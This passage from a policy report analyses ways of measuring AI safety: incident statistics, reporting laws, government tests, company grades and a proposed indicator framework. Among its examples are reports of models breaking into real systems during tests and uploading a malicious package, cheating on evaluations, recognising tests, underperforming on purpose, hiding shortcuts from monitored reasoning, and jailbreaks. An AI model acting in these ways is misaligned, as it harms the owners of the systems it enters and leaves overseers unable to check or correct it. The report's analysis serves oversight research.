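The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate incident, so a scandal that stays in the news for a month could be counted more than once. The count also omits harm that no journalist hears about. A company can keep a case out by settling privately with the victim, and a country whose government restricts the press will appear to have few incidents.

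The *Global Index for AI Safety* cited the monitor's figures as evidence that the global AI safety environment was getting worse. Recorded incidents rose from 366 in 2022 to 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in the first ten months of 2024, almost 22 times the 2022 total. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many more people then used AI and many more journalists wrote about it. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harmful events in one year and the press reports 4 per cent of them, and the next year it causes 15,000 and the press reports 40 per cent. The count rises fifteenfold, from 400 to 6,000, although the number of harmful events grew by only half.

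The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share can fall when there are more stories about other topics, such as new products or share prices.

The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older records. In 2026, the World Internet Conference used the monitor and put the total for 2024 at about 2,700, roughly a third of the earlier figure. The new method probably accounts for most of the difference.

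| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, older figures | 366 | 3,902 | 7,979 (to October) | – | – |
| OECD monitor, newer figures | – | – | about 2,700 | about 4,600 | over 4,600 (to August) |
| Stanford AI Index | – | 149 | 233 | 362 | – |

Anyone who used the older figures may need to redo their analysis. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) forecast incidents up to 2030 from data ending in October 2024, in which the busiest month had 844 incidents. In the newer figures, the 2024 average is about 225 a month.

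Stanford University's annual AI Index gives much lower totals because it relies on the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports submitted by the public. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, found the same upward trend in that database, with more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The database encourages submissions with a leaderboard, so its totals also depend on how much effort volunteers put in. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls the Stanford figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. It interprets the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it, but wider press coverage could also explain the rise.

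Reported incidents rise in all the series, and real harm has probably grown along with the number of users. But none of the series adjusts for how much people use AI. If use grew faster than harm, each use became safer on average even though total harm increased.

The monitor may be more useful for comparing types of harm than for measuring total harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A general surge in AI news would affect these shares less than the raw totals, but editors' interests would still influence the shares.

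### What companies must report by law

Legal reporting duties could reveal incidents that never reach the press. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main duties.

| Law | Reportable events | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
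| California's SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version applied only to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage.

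These laws require reports from the companies that know most about their own systems, and from 2027 California must publish an annual summary of the reports it receives. These summaries could become the first official data series on serious incidents at frontier developers. But the totals may be close to zero in most years. Each company also decides initially whether an event qualifies, and will find less to report if it investigates less.

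The EU and American figures will not be comparable, because the EU counts harm that has already happened, while California also counts one kind of dangerous deception before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count a failure that recurs. If a chatbot gives the same harmful advice to 1,000 people, a regulator could record one incident or 1,000.

The data's biggest omission is near misses. Aviation authorities learn much from planes that almost collide, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. Even developers don't detect every incident automatically. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

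### The break-ins of 2026

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported three cases on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to conceal their actions.

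OpenAI reported that one of its models had bypassed controls and affected real infrastructure, as the World Internet Conference also notes. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

If the developers had not disclosed the incidents, outsiders might have learned little about them. A company might notice an attack on its systems without knowing that an AI model under test was responsible. California's law probably would not have required Anthropic to report its four cases, because they caused no known injury and Anthropic found no deception.

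Anthropic also investigated its own models, and outsiders cannot easily check its conclusions. The break-ins are strong evidence that models can cause harm their developers did not intend. But the number of disclosures depends on how open each company is, so it is a poor guide to which developer is safest.

The public also depends on government testers to be honest. It knows that AI agents took unauthorised actions in tests at the British AI Security Institute because the institute disclosed this.

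### Tests by government institutes

AI safety institutes test models directly instead of waiting for harm. They look at three things, which can move in different directions:

- **Capability:** what a model can do, such as break into a computer network.
- **Propensity:** what it tends to do when it has the chance, such as cheat on a task.
- **Safeguards:** how hard it is for a user to make the model help with something dangerous.

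If a model's capabilities grow while its propensities and safeguards stay the same, it becomes more dangerous.

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest public series of test results. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the subjects covered.

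Capability has risen fastest. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a shorter lag leaves less time to prepare.

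The results on propensity are somewhat discouraging. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. This is one of the few published comparisons of how successive models behave, and it suggests that safety is declining, but it covers only one kind of behaviour in one developer's models.

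Safeguards showed the clearest improvement. In the trends report, the time experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, though they still succeeded with every system they tested. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with this technique would need much less skilled labour, even if the safeguards were as strong as before. A measure of safeguards therefore has to specify the attack as well as the model.

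Test conditions also affect the capability trend. The institute found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test raised their scores and changed how fast the frontier appeared to advance. Results aren't comparable if one institute lets a model work for an hour and another allows ten, or if the limit changes partway through a series.

The institutes also have access to only some models. The UK institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It can download open-weight models without asking, but a developer of closed models could submit only its better-behaved models for testing, or give testers too little time.

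### What the institutes have agreed

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Until December 2025 its name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first guide, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

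NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators who want to compare models always judge the answers with the same criteria and the same graders. They may obtain the answers differently, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform badly. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators should adjust the prompts and tools for each model, a process called capability elicitation, and record every change.

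The guide also warns that older tests are often *saturated* or *contaminated*. A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when its questions were in a model's training data. Keeping the questions private can reduce this risk. Because language models often do the grading, evaluators should compare a sample of the grades with human judgements.

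The guide is useful groundwork, but it mainly concerns capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, propensity and AI agents, as well as experiments on whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly and still have no agreed way to judge whether a model had become safer.

The network plans to cover agents next. The AI Security Institute reported that in February 2026 the network's members also left open how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around a model. The 2026 break-ins show why this matters, because the danger came from an internet connection as well as from the models.

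National interests could complicate further agreement. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said the institute would promote both American interests and rigorous measurement within the network (NIST, 2026).

### Grades for companies

Companies can be easier to compare than countries because each one makes its own decisions about testing and release. The Future of Life Institute grades them in its AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition was published in July 2026. Staff used public documents and a survey to gather evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts then graded each company from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the panel's grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

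| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Points | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got a lower grade and only Meta improved. Some of this may be noise, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Panel members also choose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them grade every domain. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is larger than the ordinary disagreement between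 experts.

The index mostly measures what companies do about safety, although its domain on current harms includes benchmark results for their models. The institute accepts that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, it cannot see how well a company protects its models from theft. Companies therefore have an incentive to publish more policies whether or not they follow them, and a company that does good work without describing it will score badly.

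The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Companies can earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. Each is one of ten indicators on information sharing, so neither can change a grade much, but a company might reasonably object to being graded on whether it agrees with the institute.

### Have companies kept their promises?

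In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments from 2023, using what the companies had disclosed. On average, companies earned little more than half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they never disclosed.

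The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

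A company's pledge is a poor baseline for an indicator if the company can rewrite it. If researchers check only the current pledge, the company can improve its record by pledging less. To account for this, researchers would need to keep each earlier version and report the changes separately.

### Do scorecards change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its index will create reputational pressure to counteract the competitive pressure on companies. Some evidence suggests that companies care. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in the index's survey for the first time. Five also answered in 2026, although xAI dropped out. But completing a survey takes little effort, and the leading companies weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them.

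Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit information, some of it previously unpublished. In the 2025 edition it fell to about 40. The researchers had changed the indicators by then, so the fall is hard to interpret, but the earlier gain did not guarantee that companies would stay open.

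Several companies also published fuller safety frameworks in 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching. Those laws are at least as likely as the grades to explain the new frameworks. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing similar companies that did and did not face a legal deadline, but there are very few frontier developers to compare.

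### Money, staff and computing power

Counting safety research is easier than measuring safety. The *Global Index for AI Safety* reports that China and the United States together produced 57 per cent of the AI safety papers from 40 countries. Safety papers made up the largest share of a country's AI papers in Singapore (9.1 per cent), followed by Saudi Arabia (8.3 per cent), although Saudi researchers had published only 217 safety papers.

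The compilers identified these papers with keywords and a language model. A researcher could therefore raise a country's total by adding a few words about safety to an abstract. The count also leaves out safety work that companies don't publish, because it comes from a database of computer science publications.

Spending figures cover only parts of the field. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million and 60 projects in its first round of grants. Developers do not report safety spending or staff in a standard way. One company might count an engineer who stops a chatbot from swearing as safety staff, while another counts only people working on loss of control.

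Computing power is scarce inside AI companies, so the amount they reserve for safety research would be a good sign of their priorities. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share, which outsiders could not have checked from public data.

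Even an honestly reported figure for the computing power used in safety research is hard to interpret without the developer's total. If a developer doubles the amount for safety from 10 units to 20 while its total grows from 100 to 400, safety's share halves from 10 to 5 per cent. It is unclear whether the amount or the share matters more, because some safety problems may need a fixed amount of work, while others grow with the models.

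### Safety scores that measure capability

A model can also score better on a safety test without becoming safer in the way people assume. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured anything beyond general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, which combined its results on ordinary capability tests so as to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked these capability scores.

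Scores on many safety tests correlated closely with models' general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, so capability accounted for around 64 per cent of the variation in scores (0.8 squared). On some other tests, more capable models scored worse because they contained more knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon.

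Evaluators can allow for this by comparing each model's safety score with the score expected at its level of capability. Suppose that, across many models, the expected safety score is 30 plus half the capability score.

| Model | Capability | Expected safety score | Actual safety score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Newer | 90 | 75 | 74 | −1 |

The newer model scores 12 points higher on safety, but slightly lower than expected for its capability. A developer could advertise the 12-point gain as the result of its safety work, although the model would probably have improved that much without that work.

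The 12 points still matter, because a more truthful model is better for its users whatever the reason. But the adjusted figure is a better measure of whether safety research is keeping up, which a government would want to know before allowing more powerful models.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Many of the others may report differences due to chance. The Future of Life Institute uses four sets of safety benchmarks, but advises readers to treat the results as a floor because the tests miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots.

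### Publishing the best result

Developers usually choose which tests to report, and they can run a test many times before publishing. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions of a model, and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about two points. The best of the ten will on average score about three points above the true level. If the developer publishes only that result, the model will look safer than it is, even though the score is reported accurately.

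Companies have done something similar with capability rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, before releasing Llama 4. Requiring developers to register tests in advance and publish every result would help, much as it does with drug trials, but it would not address models that behave differently when tested.

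### Models that recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Models have improved a great deal since. In April 2026 the UK institute reported that an AI agent it had put in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

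Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Models can also hide abilities. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes that the UK institute found some models could deliberately underperform when told to. This finding does not show that models do so unprompted.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It may behave well because good behaviour scored well in training. In the Anthropic cases, however, the models behaved recklessly partly because they mistook real systems for a simulation. Testers who see bad behaviour in an obviously artificial setting might therefore overestimate the danger in ordinary use. More realistic tests would reduce both errors, but they would also make it easier for a mistake to affect real people.

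### When a model stops admitting to shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to take a shortcut by getting a program to pass its tests without making it work. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning during a training run.

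Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Training had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning more often, so reading the reasoning became a less reliable way to catch them. An indicator that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement despite this change.

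This is an example of Goodhart's law in a model, and Google did not intend it. Google could detect the change because it could find shortcuts without relying on what the model wrote about them. It cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. A government that judged developers by how rarely their models mentioned misbehaviour would give them a reason to penalise those mentions. Outside testers would struggle to detect such a change, since they would need both the model's private reasoning and an independent record of what it had done.

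## What would goals, targets and indicators for AI safety look like?

Campaigners, researchers and governments have suggested broad aims for AI safety. None of their texts is an indicator framework, which would also need defined statistics, baselines, data sources and a way to check the results.

### Goals without indicators

Gwyn Glasser's *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, a post on an online forum about AI safety, openly copies the SDGs. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape economies and security. Glasser collected the measures recommended in about 50 overviews by companies, governments, academics and campaign groups, sorted them by purpose and showed the result to six experts. The three goals that emerged are to develop the means of creating safe TAI, to ensure that TAI is safe once deployed, and to make society resilient to the disruption it causes.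 There are nine subgoals:

1. technical means of creating safe AI
2. best practices for creating it
3. regulatory visibility, so that governments know what developers are doing
4. more government control of AI
5. security against bad actors
6. incentives for frontier developers to make AI safe
7. resilience to disruption
8. resilience to catastrophe
9. cross-cutting measures that support several of the others

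The post also maps how these subgoals depend on one another, which would help with planning because, for example, regulators cannot enforce safe methods that nobody has developed. But no subgoal has a target level, a deadline or a statistic to measure it. Some would also make poor indicators, since a government could increase its control of AI by using the technology to watch its critics. Replying to a reader, Glasser suggested that an international body could set minimum objectives for states to meet by a given time, but did not propose any.

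The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced "red lines", which are outright bans on certain uses or behaviours of AI. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but do not endorse any particular red line. They leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so there is nothing to measure yet.

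Governments have been vaguer still. In the United Nations' 2024 *Global Digital Compact*, they promised to develop targets and indicators for internet access by 2030. They also aimed to increase the data available for monitoring the SDGs by 50 per cent. For AI, they promised a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both now exist, but the Compact's section on AI has no targets or indicators. Governments could add some at the high-level review that the United Nations plans for the third quarter of 2027.

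The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, gives the text of a call that France organised. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, test results in a standard format, and closer agreement on how to classify incidents, but they set no target levels or dates. CeSIA told Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, that the declaration "lacks teeth", though CeSIA also runs the campaign for red lines and so has its own proposal to promote.

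Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussions on an AI Risk Management Framework with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight. He wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But he leaves office at the end of December, and if governments are only beginning to talk, they are very unlikely to agree on red lines by then.

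Others would wait for the successor to the SDGs, or add to the existing list. *Hybrid global governance for responsible and inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Zaidan, Truby and colleagues, 2025) proposes an 18th goal on responsible and inclusive AI, and a session at United Nations University proposed one called "AI for Humanity". Both are much broader than safety. Aspen Digital's *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) is closer to an indicator framework because it proposes that the UN panel develop metrics and the Global Dialogue set targets. However, it focuses mainly on whether AI helps with aims such as food security and decent work, and a model could do well on all of these and still be easy to misuse.

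The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, produced one of the few numerical targets for AI safety. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The target has no deadline and no definition of safety spending. Until companies count this spending in the same way, a developer could reach a third by relabelling existing staff as safety researchers.

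### An illustrative framework

The illustrative framework below shows what filling these gaps would involve. No government has proposed its levels or dates, which assume that states adopt the framework by the end of 2027. The five goals cover subjects that governments have already endorsed in Paris or discussed in Bridgetown. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also lists several of these subjects, such as system evaluation and incident response, as research priorities.

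The last column gives each indicator's tier today and, in brackets, a guess at the tier it could reach by 2030.

| Indicator | Unit | Target | Baseline | Data source | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal 1: Developers test frontier AI before release** | | | | | |
| 1.1 Developers with a legal duty to have outsiders test their models | % of frontier developers | 100% by 2029 | Unknown | National laws | III (I) |
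| 1.2 Releases that followed a published independent test | % of frontier releases | 95% by 2029 | None | Register of releases and test reports | III (II) |
| 1.3 Unauthorised actions by AI agents in a common set of tests | Per 1,000 test runs | Half the 2028 rate by 2030 | Collect in 2028 | AI safety institutes | III (III) |
| **Goal 2: Governments learn quickly of incidents and near misses** | | | | | |
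| 2.1 States with legal duties to report both | % of states | 80% by 2030 | About a quarter of 24 countries for incidents; unknown for near misses | National laws and regulators | III (I) |
| 2.2 Delay between a company's first record of an event and its report | Median hours | 72 by 2029 | None | Regulators | III (II) |
| 2.3 Serious events that a regulator knew of before the press did | % of known events | 90% by 2030 | None | Regulators' files and news monitors | III (II) |
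| **Goal 3: Models are secure against theft and misuse** | | | | | |
| 3.1 Developers that passed an independent security audit in the past year | % of frontier developers | 100% by 2029 | None | Auditors | III (II) |
| 3.2 Time experts need to get round a model's safeguards | Hours ÷ hours required for that model | At least 1 for every new model by 2029 | Several hours in British tests; no required level | AI safety institutes | III (III) |
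| **Goal 4: Governments can act in an AI emergency** | | | | | |
| 4.1 States that held an unannounced exercise in the past two years | % of states | 60% by 2030 | None | Outside observers | III (II) |
| 4.2 Time taken to shut down or block a chosen AI system in an exercise | Median hours | 4 by 2030 | None | Outside observers | III (II) |
| **Goal 5: Every country can have AI systems tested** | | | | | |
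| 5.1 States that can obtain tests from their own institute or a shared centre | % of states | 75% by 2030 | Unknown; nine countries and the EU are in the institutes' network | Institutes | III (I) |
| 5.2 People whose main language has a common safety test | % of world population | 80% by 2030 | None | Institutes and censuses | III (II) |
| 5.3 Gap between two institutes' scores for the same model | Percentage points | 5 or less by 2029 | None | Joint tests | III (II) |

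All 13 indicators start in Tier III because states have not agreed on a method for any of them. In 2025 the IAEG-SDGs refused new indicators without an agreed method, and the same rule would exclude this whole list. AI would need the 2016 approach, when statisticians admitted unfinished indicators but labelled them as unfinished. A deadline for each method would stop an indicator from staying in Tier III indefinitely.

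Most of the baselines are also missing, so many of these levels are guesses. For indicator 1.3, testers would collect a year of data before applying the target. The same approach would be wise for several other indicators, although it would give developers a reason to do badly in the baseline year to make later progress look better.

Each indicator also gives somebody a way to cheat.

| Indicator | Likely gaming | Safeguard |
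|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Duty to test | A developer calls a new model an update | Define a release by its change in capability |
| 1.2 Tested releases | Testers get two days or a restricted version | Set minimum time and access, and publish both |
| 1.3 Unauthorised actions | Developers train models to recognise the tests | Keep the tests private and replace them every year |
| 2.1 Duty to report | A government passes a law and ignores it | Send the regulator a trial report |
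| 2.2 Reporting delay | A company puts off recording an event | Compare reports with system logs |
| 2.3 Events known first | A regulator narrows its definition of "serious" | Apply one definition to a sample from every country |
| 3.1 Security audits | A developer hires a lenient auditor | Assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund |
| 3.2 Strength of safeguards | A developer blocks only last year's attacks | Use new attackers with a fixed budget of time and computing power |
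| 4.1 Exercises | A ministry warns its staff | Let observers choose the date |
| 4.2 Shutdown time | Officials pick a system that is easy to switch off | Let observers choose the system |
| 5.1 Access to tests | A government opens an office without testers | Count only bodies that published a test in the past year |
| 5.2 Languages | An institute runs an English test through a translator | Have native speakers check a sample |
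| 5.3 Agreement between institutes | Institutes compare notes first | Collect both scores before releasing either |

Some of these safeguards cost more than the indicator itself. Replacing a set of agent tests every year takes skilled staff and prevents direct comparison of results from one year to the next. Running some old and new tests on the same models would let testers link the two series, as statisticians do when they revise a price index.

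### A definition sheet for indicator 2.1

Two officials in different countries need more than a line in a table to reach the same answer. WHO's technical sheet for maternal mortality specifies details such as whether a death on day 43 counts. A similar sheet for incident reporting might read as follows.

| Field | Definition |
|---|---|
| Numerator | States where a law in force obliges developers and operators of frontier AI to report both incidents and near misses to a public authority |
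| Denominator | All 193 UN member states, whether or not they host a frontier developer |
| Incident | An event in which the development, use or failure of AI causes a death, a serious injury, major damage to property or the loss of an essential service |
| Near miss | An event that would probably have caused such harm but for luck or somebody's intervention. Three kinds always count: an AI agent entering a real computer system without permission, an attempt to steal a frontier model, and a system resisting shutdown outside a sealed test |
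| Evidence required | The text of the law and the date it took effect; the name of the authority; a penalty for failing to report; an annual public summary, even if it records no reports |
| Exclusions | Bills; laws not yet in force; voluntary schemes; laws for a single sector, such as medicine; duties that fall only on the victim; behaviour that stays inside a sealed test |
| Federal countries | A state or provincial law counts only if it covers every frontier developer in the country |
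| Verification | Two reviewers read each law separately. The custodian sends a trial report and records whether anyone answers. Governments have 30 days to comment but no veto |
| Result | Yes, No (reviewers confirmed that there is no such law) or Not known |

The share is the number of states marked Yes, divided by 193. Suppose reviewers mark 60 states Yes, 100 No and 33 Not known. The headline figure is 31 per cent, but the true share would be 48 per cent if all 33 turned out to have such a law. Publishing both figures is fairer than assuming a state has no law because reviewers could not find the document. It also shows how much of any later rise came from better research.

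The wording about near misses has to be specific because companies will read it closely. It would have covered the break-ins of 2026, when models under test entered outside companies' systems, because the systems were real and the models had no permission. California's law, by contrast, probably did not cover the cases that Anthropic disclosed.

Under this strict test, most EU members would probably be marked No, because the EU's AI Act makes companies report serious harm after it happens but not near misses. The baseline could then be close to zero, even though about a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment have a duty to report incidents. The custodian could reduce the problem by publishing a separate figure for each duty. A government that has done half the work would then get some credit instead of a No.

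A law can also discourage the reports it requires. If every near miss leads to a fine, engineers will avoid recording them. Aviation authorities often protect people who promptly report an honest mistake, and an AI law could do the same. The Paris signatories have promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would help when a company does not want to report a problem.

### Who counts in the denominator?

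Suppose that by 2030, 180 of the 193 UN members have passed the law described above. Coverage is 93 per cent, above the 80 per cent target, but the other 13 states host 14 of the world's 20 frontier developers and 85 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Stanciuc reports that neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

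The three ways of counting are versions of one formula:

Coverage = (total weight of the states that comply ÷ total weight of all states) × 100

States can be weighted equally, by their number of frontier developers, or by their share of frontier computing power. The last column shows the result if the largest host, with nine developers and 55 per cent of the computing power, then passes the law.

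| Weight | Complying | Total | Coverage | Coverage after the largest host joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state counts as 1 | 180 | 193 | 93% | 94% |
| Frontier developers | 6 | 20 | 30% | 75% |
| Frontier computing power | 15 | 100 | 15% | 70% |

The choice of headline indicator would affect how the framework's administrators behave. If the indicator is a count of states, persuading one small country raises it by as much as persuading the largest host, and is far easier.

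Counting states and counting developers both have faults. States are easy to count and every government accepts the list, but the result is a poor measure of danger. Counting developers is closer to the purpose because they would file the reports, but it requires deciding which companies are at the frontier. If the frontier is defined as a fixed level of capability, the list will grow every year as that level becomes cheaper to reach. If it is defined as a fixed distance behind the best model, a developer with a dangerous model will drop off the list merely because a better model has appeared. It is safer to keep a developer on the list if it meets either definition, and to publish coverage for the original companies separately so that new entrants do not distort the trend.

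Computing power is the best guide to where the next powerful models could come from, but the figures are largely private estimates. Companies can also rent machines abroad. If an American developer trains a model in a Gulf state, the computing power counts as the Gulf state's by location but as American by ownership, and the two countries may have different laws. Much frontier computing power is also used to answer users' questions rather than to train models.

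Weighting by host state can also understate coverage. The EU's law, for example, applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. If three of the 14 developers outside the complying states sell in a market that obliges them to report, nine of the 20 developers, or 45 per cent, must report. A large market could therefore raise coverage without the host state's consent. This works less well for models that a developer uses only internally.

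The most informative headline indicator would be the share of frontier developers that must report under at least one qualifying law. Outsiders could check it against a public list of companies, which they cannot do for computing power. The count of states should still appear next to it, because it measures how many governments would hear about an incident on their own territory.

### What is in it for states without frontier developers?

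An AI safety framework would place most of its demands on a few rich and powerful countries, whereas the MDGs placed most of theirs on poor ones. Other countries' governments might wonder why they should report data for the framework.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in Bridgetown that a frontier developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. Indicator 4.2 would measure whether such a switch works. Barbados could block a service within its borders, but only the host state or the developer could stop the model itself, so the custodian should publish the times for blocking a service and for stopping a model separately.

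Goal 5 offers these states more. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's account of a brief by the UN's scientific panel. A test in English will not find such failures, and a frontier developer has little commercial reason to look for them in a language with few customers. Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models, which would be cheaper than a national institute for every small island. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, but the money may not arrive, as many statistical offices found after 2015.

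Small states would also gain influence. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Together they could give developers a reason to act on the indicators. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued in a message to the summit that agreement with the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets. If enough importing countries took that view, they could use the indicators to decide which developers qualified.

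The framework could ask most states for very little information, to keep the burden down. Only four of its indicators (2.1, 4.1, 4.2 and 5.1) need information from every country. Developers, auditors and AI safety institutes would supply most of the rest. However, 180 governments could spend years improving these four figures while the main risks grew elsewhere. That is a good reason to report the results for host states separately, but not to leave out the other states, where most of the people whom AI could harm live.

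### Laws, performance or harm?

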